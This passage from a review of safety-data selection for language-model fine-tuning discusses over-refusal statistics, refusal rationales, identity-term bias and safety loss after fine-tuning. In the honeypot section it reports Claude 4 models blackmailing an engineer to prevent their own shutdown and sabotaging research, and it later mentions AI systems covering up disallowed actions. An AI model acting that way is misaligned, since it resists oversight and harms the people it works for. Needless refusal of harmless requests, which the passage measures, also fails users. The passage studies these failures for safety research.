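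Removing the statement did not make the models noticeably easier to attack. Averaged over four tests, including WildJailbreak, Llama complied with 20% of harmful requests after training on rationales alone and 21% after training on both parts. Rationales that named the dangerous act, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", worked better than general remarks about this kind of behaviour, and raised Llama's share of harmless prompts answered to 80%. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) supports the same idea. It reports that false refusals by Llama 2 7B fell steadily, with no loss of safety, as the share of replies that reflect on a request's safety before answering rose from none to all.

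Filters that select good refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" therefore keep the replies most likely to cause over-refusal and discard rationales that only imply a refusal.

### Fourteen thousand examples against sixty thousand

In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that a smaller safety dataset avoids over-refusal. They argue that adding safety data without regard to its kind makes a model "overly safe", meaning it refuses more without understanding why. They divide harmful prompts into three kinds. Explicit prompts contain a dangerous or forbidden item without bad intent, implicit prompts have bad intent without naming such an item, and mixed prompts have both.

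Tan and colleagues added varying amounts of implicit and explicit data to about 260,000 general examples and trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO. Gains from implicit data levelled off at about 3,000 examples, whereas safety on explicit prompts was still rising as the explicit data approached 100,000. They attribute the difference to knowledge, because a model can learn the general idea of bad intent from a few thousand cases but has to learn separately that acetomorphine is heroin and acetaminophen is a common painkiller. Letting the model look up information and review its own answer raised its safety score on explicit prompts from 73% to 90%, which fits this explanation.

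On this basis they chose 10,000 explicit, 3,000 implicit and 1,000 mixed examples. They also changed the training method, with a version of DPO that masks the less important parts of each reply so that training ignores them. Their headline comparison sets the 14,000 examples with the new method against 60,000 with ordinary DPO. An ablation, in which they trained on the same 14,000 examples with ordinary DPO, separates the two changes. For Qwen2-7B, in per cent:

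| Safety data and method | Safe replies to difficult real prompts | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 79.5 |
| 20,000, DPO | 69.9 | 79.3 |
| 60,000, DPO | 76.6 | 71.0 |
| 14,000 chosen, DPO | 75.3 | 80.3 |
| 14,000 chosen, masked DPO | 90.2 | 80.4 |

With the same method, the chosen examples did about as well as 60,000 examples and clearly better than 20,000. Choosing the data therefore greatly reduced the number of examples needed, but the entire lead over the larger set came from the new method. The difficult prompts also came from the company's own search app. On two other safety tests, each run with Qwen and Llama 3, the 60,000 examples did better in three of four comparisons, even against the new method.

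The choice of data did protect general ability, which fell by more than eight points with 60,000 examples and not at all with 14,000. However, the general tests cover school exams, mathematics, coding and similar tasks, on which a model can lose points by refusing, forgetting or answering badly. Tan and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, so their results show that a large safety set can damage a model, but not that it made the model refuse too much.

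The chosen set could even make over-refusal worse. More than two thirds of it consists of explicit prompts, in which the user means no harm. In one published example, a user describes a drug user with a racial slur and asks how to stay safe, and the reply labelled safe is a flat refusal. That reply follows the developers' policy, but it trains the model to refuse a request because it contains a slur.

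### Model size

The best mixture also depends on the model's size. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes training its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models on many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data. The smaller model needed a larger share of safety data to become about as safe as the larger one, and it was harder to balance its safety against false refusals. Meta attributes this to the larger model being better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from harmless ones that resemble them, which Meta calls "borderline."

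Meta therefore used different mixtures for different sizes. It collected borderline prompts alongside the adversarial ones and used a higher proportion of them in harder risk areas. It also found the quality of safety data "more critical than the quantity". This favours filtering, though Meta dealt with poor data partly by rewriting replies as well as checking them. Meta measured safety and false refusals on internal tests, so outsiders can't reproduce the comparison.

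Using a larger model doesn't make up for badly written refusals in the training data. When Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-70B on 256 refusals without rationales, it answered only 38% of XSTest's harmless prompts, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter model did. When the refusals included rationales, it answered 75%. A data mixture tuned on a small model may contain too much safety data for a large one, but the form of the replies seems to matter at both sizes.

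### A filter on identity terms

Average over-refusal can hide large differences between groups of people. To test whether the uneven use of identity terms in HH-RLHF affected refusals, Chehbouni and colleagues removed every example whose prompt contained any of 50 such terms. They did not intend the result as an improved dataset. "Muslim" and "Jewish" had appeared more often in the red-teaming part, while "old" and "young" had appeared more often in the helpfulness part.

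They trained three small, older models with DPO, choosing ones without extensive earlier safety training. The models refused the following shares of XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, in per cent:

| Model | Safe, full set | Safe, filtered | Unsafe, full set | Unsafe, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7 | 23.2 | 61.2 | 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0 | 17.2 | 44.2 | 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0 | 21.4 | 62.5 | 59.3 |

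The filter lowered refusals of safe prompts for two models and refusals of unsafe prompts for all three. The difference between the two refusal rates, a rough measure of how well a model distinguishes the prompts, barely changed for GPT-2 and OPT and shrank by six points for Pythia. Deleting the terms mostly made the models refuse less often, without making their refusals more accurate. The filtered set was also smaller, and Chehbouni and colleagues did not train on a random subset of the same size, so the loss of data could account for some of the change.

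They then put each of the 50 terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. After training on the full set, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Filtering lowered the rate for almost every group. These rates include some confused replies, because the test counted any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and the models had learned to apologise for not understanding. The researchers labelled about 4,200 of the chosen red-teaming replies by hand and found that 44.5% were failures of this kind, such as nonsense or a request to repeat the question, and only 11.8% were proper refusals or explanations.

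A relevance filter could have the opposite effect from deleting the terms. If it kept only the red-teaming examples, it would keep hostile mentions of each group and discard the ordinary ones. The low refusal rate for "older" probably depends on ordinary mentions in the helpfulness data, so such a filter might increase refusals of harmless requests about groups that had low refusal rates with the original data.

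### Checking a filter before training

A filter needs to keep harmless requests that share words, framing and subject with the harmful ones. A developer can check whether it does by counting refusals before and after filtering. Suppose the library's training set has 200 requests containing the word "borrowed", and the replies refuse 120 of them (60%) and answer 80. If a relevance filter removes 70 of the answered requests because they are harmless, refusals make up 120 of the remaining 130, or 92%. The chatbot can now do well on its training data by refusing whenever it sees the word. A developer can do the same count for role-play openings, identity terms and languages.

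Counting words will miss subtler differences between requests, which matched pairs can help catch. López-Ávila and colleagues had a model turn each harmful prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless counterpart on the same subject. Adding pairs like these to the training data cut refusals of the harmless halves of held-out pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful halves fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. A developer can also run the filter on such pairs before training. If it keeps nearly all the harmful halves and few of the harmless ones, it is selecting for harm rather than relevance.

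Filters on generated replies tend to remove the prompts a model handles worst. López-Ávila and colleagues kept a harmful prompt only if the model, told to refuse, produced a refusal that a classifier accepted. With one attempt per prompt, this removed 8,009 prompts, almost a fifth of the total. Up to four rounds of retries with stronger instructions reduced that number to 79. Harmless prompts can be lost in the same way. Gupta and colleagues kept a harmless look-alike only if their model answered it at least once in four attempts, which removed about 9% of the look-alikes for the 8-billion-parameter model. The model had refused these requests every time, so they were the ones for which it most needed an example of a proper answer.

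Putting harmful prompts back into the fine-tuning data can make a model refuse more harmless requests. When López-Ávila and colleagues filled the gaps with general-purpose refusals, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 15.2% to 25.2% in models whose harmless replies came from SafeChain. It fell from 5.2% to 4.4% when the model had written the harmless replies itself and a classifier had checked them. A developer who replaces lost refusals should therefore check the source of the harmless replies as well as their number.

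## Whether examples must resemble the situations that matter

Developers who filter safety data for relevance often define relevance as resemblance to a test, so they keep the training examples closest to the prompts on which the model fails. They can instead keep examples that teach a general disposition, such as concern for people outside the conversation, and hope the model applies it in situations that neither the training set nor the test contains. The evidence so far favours the general approach for broad failings and close resemblance for narrow, known threats. If someone will fine-tune the model again, resemblance to that later data can also help or hurt, depending on when the model is trained on the safety examples.

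### Training on honeypots and on advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests known as honeypots, a model working as an autonomous agent had a goal and an unethical way to reach it. Some models blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three honeypots that covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

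The researchers first trained on scenarios similar in structure to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and a language-model judge checked that the assistant had not misbehaved. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the score of Anthropic's own preference model worked even worse, probably because that model was unreliable at scoring such cases.

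Changing the replies helped far more than selecting them. While generating the transcripts, the researchers instructed the assistant, for example, to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act transparently. They removed these instructions before training. In these transcripts, the assistant still turned down the bait but reasoned more about its ethical obligations. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3%.

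They then tried a set much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It matched the best honeypot result with one twenty-eighth of the data:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, filtered for correct behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, replies with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
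| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Anthropic's automated alignment assessment is a separate audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. On an older version of it, the model trained on advice did better overall than the models trained on either size of honeypot set. Two released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence.

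Good replies seem to matter at least as much as the choice of situation, so the advice set's success doesn't show that distance from the test is an advantage in itself. In the last step of preparing that set, Claude rewrote each reply using the relevant part of Anthropic's guidance. Without that step the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The published description of the honeypot set that reached 3% includes no such step, but that set was about ten times as large. A filter can't supply good replies if the pool has none.

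### Documents, stories and the limits of generalisation

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on material that most relevance filters would discard: generated documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about AI systems behaving well. Together, the documents and stories lowered a test model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning and appeared in a light version of the automated assessment.

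The researchers don't know which feature of the stories mattered. They wrote many of the stories to model psychological health, such as handling self-criticism, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked. Developers therefore can't yet base a rule for selecting examples on this result.

What a model learns from an example also depends on what it has learned before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing their intended behaviour and then fine-tuned them on alignment examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. A filter that scores each example on its own can't predict which values a model will adopt.

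In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a more pessimistic assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also pointed to recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions.

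The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some datasets generalize further than others, but they tested this on a limited set of scenarios and mostly on small and mid-sized Claude models. A year after the first blackmail tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, reported four more failures by frontier models in new scenarios, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These cases don't show which training data was at fault, but they do show that a good score on last year's scenarios guarantees little about behavior in new ones.

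### How a filter comes to fit its benchmark

Suppose the library tests its chatbot only with plain questions about what other people have borrowed, and its filter keeps the training pairs closest to those questions. The filter drops pairs with other kinds of requests, such as one to export the overdue list or one from someone who claims to be paying a relative's fine. Training on the filtered set instead of the full set lowers the rate at which the chatbot discloses loans from 10% to 2% for plain questions, but raises it from 10% to 25% for the other requests.

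The benchmark shows a fivefold improvement. But if half of real requests take the other forms, disclosures rise from 10% to 13.5%. The filter increases disclosures overall once those forms make up more than about 35% of requests.

Luck can also make a filter look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 filters, all of which leave the true failure rate at 10%, and measures each on 300 prompts. The measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to have a failure rate of about 7%, and the developer will probably choose it for that reason.

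A held-out audit can reveal both problems, provided its prompts were not used to choose the filter. On fresh prompts of the same kind, the lucky filter's rate returns to about 10%. That check would miss the library's problem, because fresh plain questions would again give 2%. To find it, the library needs to test requests in forms that the benchmark lacks, just as Anthropic needed an assessment that went beyond honeypots.

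Training on cases that resemble the test also makes the test unreliable. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. An audit becomes unreliable in the same way if the developer runs it after every change to the filter and keeps the version that scores best.

### Similar safety data before later training

Many users fine-tune a released model on their own data, which can undo much of its safety training, as it did for the models of Guan and colleagues. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* whether safety lasts longer when the original safety examples resemble the later fine-tuning data or when they differ from it.

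They started with 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and safe replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each safety example, they took the model's hidden state at the last token of the reply and computed its average cosine similarity to the examples in the later dataset. They then made separate sets of the most similar, least similar and randomly chosen examples, with 1,000 or 5,000 examples in each. They trained base models on 52,000 general conversations mixed with one of these sets, then fine-tuned them on the later data.

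The researchers used four kinds of later data: 52,000 general instructions from Alpaca, 16,000 conversations with summaries from SAMSum, 100 harmless requests for lists, and 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Averaged over two Llama 2 and two Gemma 2 models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, the shares of harmful answers, in per cent, were:

| Safety examples | Before later training | After Alpaca | After SAMSum | After lists | After harmful answers |
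|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 82.2 |
| All 7,774 | 10.3 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| 5,000 most similar | 17.9 | 59.8 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 79.8 |
| 5,000 random | 13.2 | 58.0 | 64.1 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| 5,000 least similar | 12.7 | 54.7 | 60.2 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| 1,000 most similar | 28.6 | 66.0 | 72.4 | 73.9 | 76.7 |
| 1,000 random | 27.2 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 74.8 |
| 1,000 least similar | 24.9 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 67.5 | 70.8 |

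The least similar examples left the model safer than the most similar ones in 31 of 32 comparisons across models, tasks and sizes. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that similar safety data teaches the model a narrow set of refusals, which break down when the model overfits to the later task. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, but their consistent direction is harder to attribute to chance. The two subsets of 5,000 also share at least 2,226 examples, which probably reduces the difference in safety between them.

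But part of the gap existed before the later training. With 5,000 examples, the models trained on the most similar ones were 5.2 points less safe before training on Alpaca and 5.1 points less safe after it. The least similar examples may simply have been better safety data. The Llama 2 7B results are clearer evidence that these examples made safety last longer. Its two versions started within half a point of each other at both dataset sizes, and were between 3 and 7 points apart after training on Alpaca or SAMSum.

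The table also supports keeping the volume. After fine-tuning on Alpaca or SAMSum, the two large harmless tasks, models were safest when they had trained on all 7,774 safety examples. Dropping the 2,774 most similar ones raised the share of harmful answers by about 5 points after Alpaca and 8 after SAMSum. Similarity is therefore useful for choosing which examples to keep when a developer has to cut the set to a fixed size, but it is not a reason to cut the set. After fine-tuning on the lists or the harmful answers, the least similar 5,000 examples did slightly better than the full set, but no safety set protected the models well against 100 harmful answers.

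### Choosing examples for a known task

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can mix safety examples into the later fine-tuning data. In the experiments on Llama 2 7B, doing so mattered more than the similarity of the original set. A model trained on the 5,000 least similar examples gave harmful answers to 39.7% of prompts after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The rate was 27.7% for a model trained on the 5,000 most similar examples and then fine-tuned on Alpaca with a few safety examples mixed in.

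The company can choose those safety examples by how strongly the customer's data works against them. Training on a task example makes a refusal less likely when the gradients of the two point in opposing directions. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DualSelect, which selects safety examples that conflict with the task and that the model is at risk of forgetting. It updates this selection during training and keeps task examples that are compatible with the selected safety examples. On models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, it raised the average safety score by at least 5.1 points over the strongest alternative, as measured by one judge.

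Other methods choose examples based on what the model lacks. Prompts that the model had answered unsafely typically make up less than a tenth of *GR-SAP*'s generated set, so it takes half of its added safety examples from them if there are enough. *DataRx* has the model answer each harmful prompt, then scores both that answer and the stored refusal by how much closer their hidden states are to those of known refusals than to those of harmful answers. It selects the examples with the widest gap between the two scores.

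The *DataRx* experiments added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over seven tasks, in per cent, with safety examples from BeaverTails or from another public set, Aegis:

| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5 7B, BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B, Aegis | Qwen2.5 7B, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 19.1 |
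| Random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 7.5 | 13.8 |
| Refusals from every category | 27.9 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Rewritten in the style of the task | 20.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| Widest gap (DataRx) | 13.7 | 12.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made the models much less safe than adding nothing, which the paper attributes to noisy samples. Choosing only refusals, as Pham and colleagues recommend, removed most of the damage. Selecting for the widest gap helped further, but on Aegis it beat refusals from every category by less than two points. Safer models also generally refused more harmless requests.

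Rewriting the safety examples to resemble the task lowered attack success in every column compared with random examples. This seems to conflict with Hsiung and colleagues' finding that safety training wears off sooner when its data resembles the later task, but the timing differs. In their study, the safety examples came first, so the later task could overwrite what the model had learned from them. Here the model saw both kinds of example together, so a shared style may have helped it learn to refuse harmful requests in the format of the task. The rewriting may also have repaired some bad replies, which would explain why it helped so much more with BeaverTails.

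### Threats that call for close examples

Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as weakness to one jailbreak. They object to training directly on honeypots because they regard blackmail as a symptom of a wider failure. Canale's backdoor, which required examples containing the trigger, is an extreme case of a narrow problem.

Optimising for benchmarks can also produce improvements that carry over to other settings. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods and data to reduce ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on several safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer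 conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks may have helped, since a trick that works on only one of them gains little. But the agents could change the training method as well as the data, so the result is weak evidence about filtering alone.

Even for a broad failure, it seems to help if the training examples somewhat resemble the setting in which the model will work. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail largely to a gap in coverage. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, whereas the honeypots made it an agent with access to email. When they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the training chats, misbehaviour on the honeypots fell faster, even though the users' requests had not changed and the tools did not help answer them. A filter that removed the unused tool definitions as irrelevant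 would have made these examples less effective.
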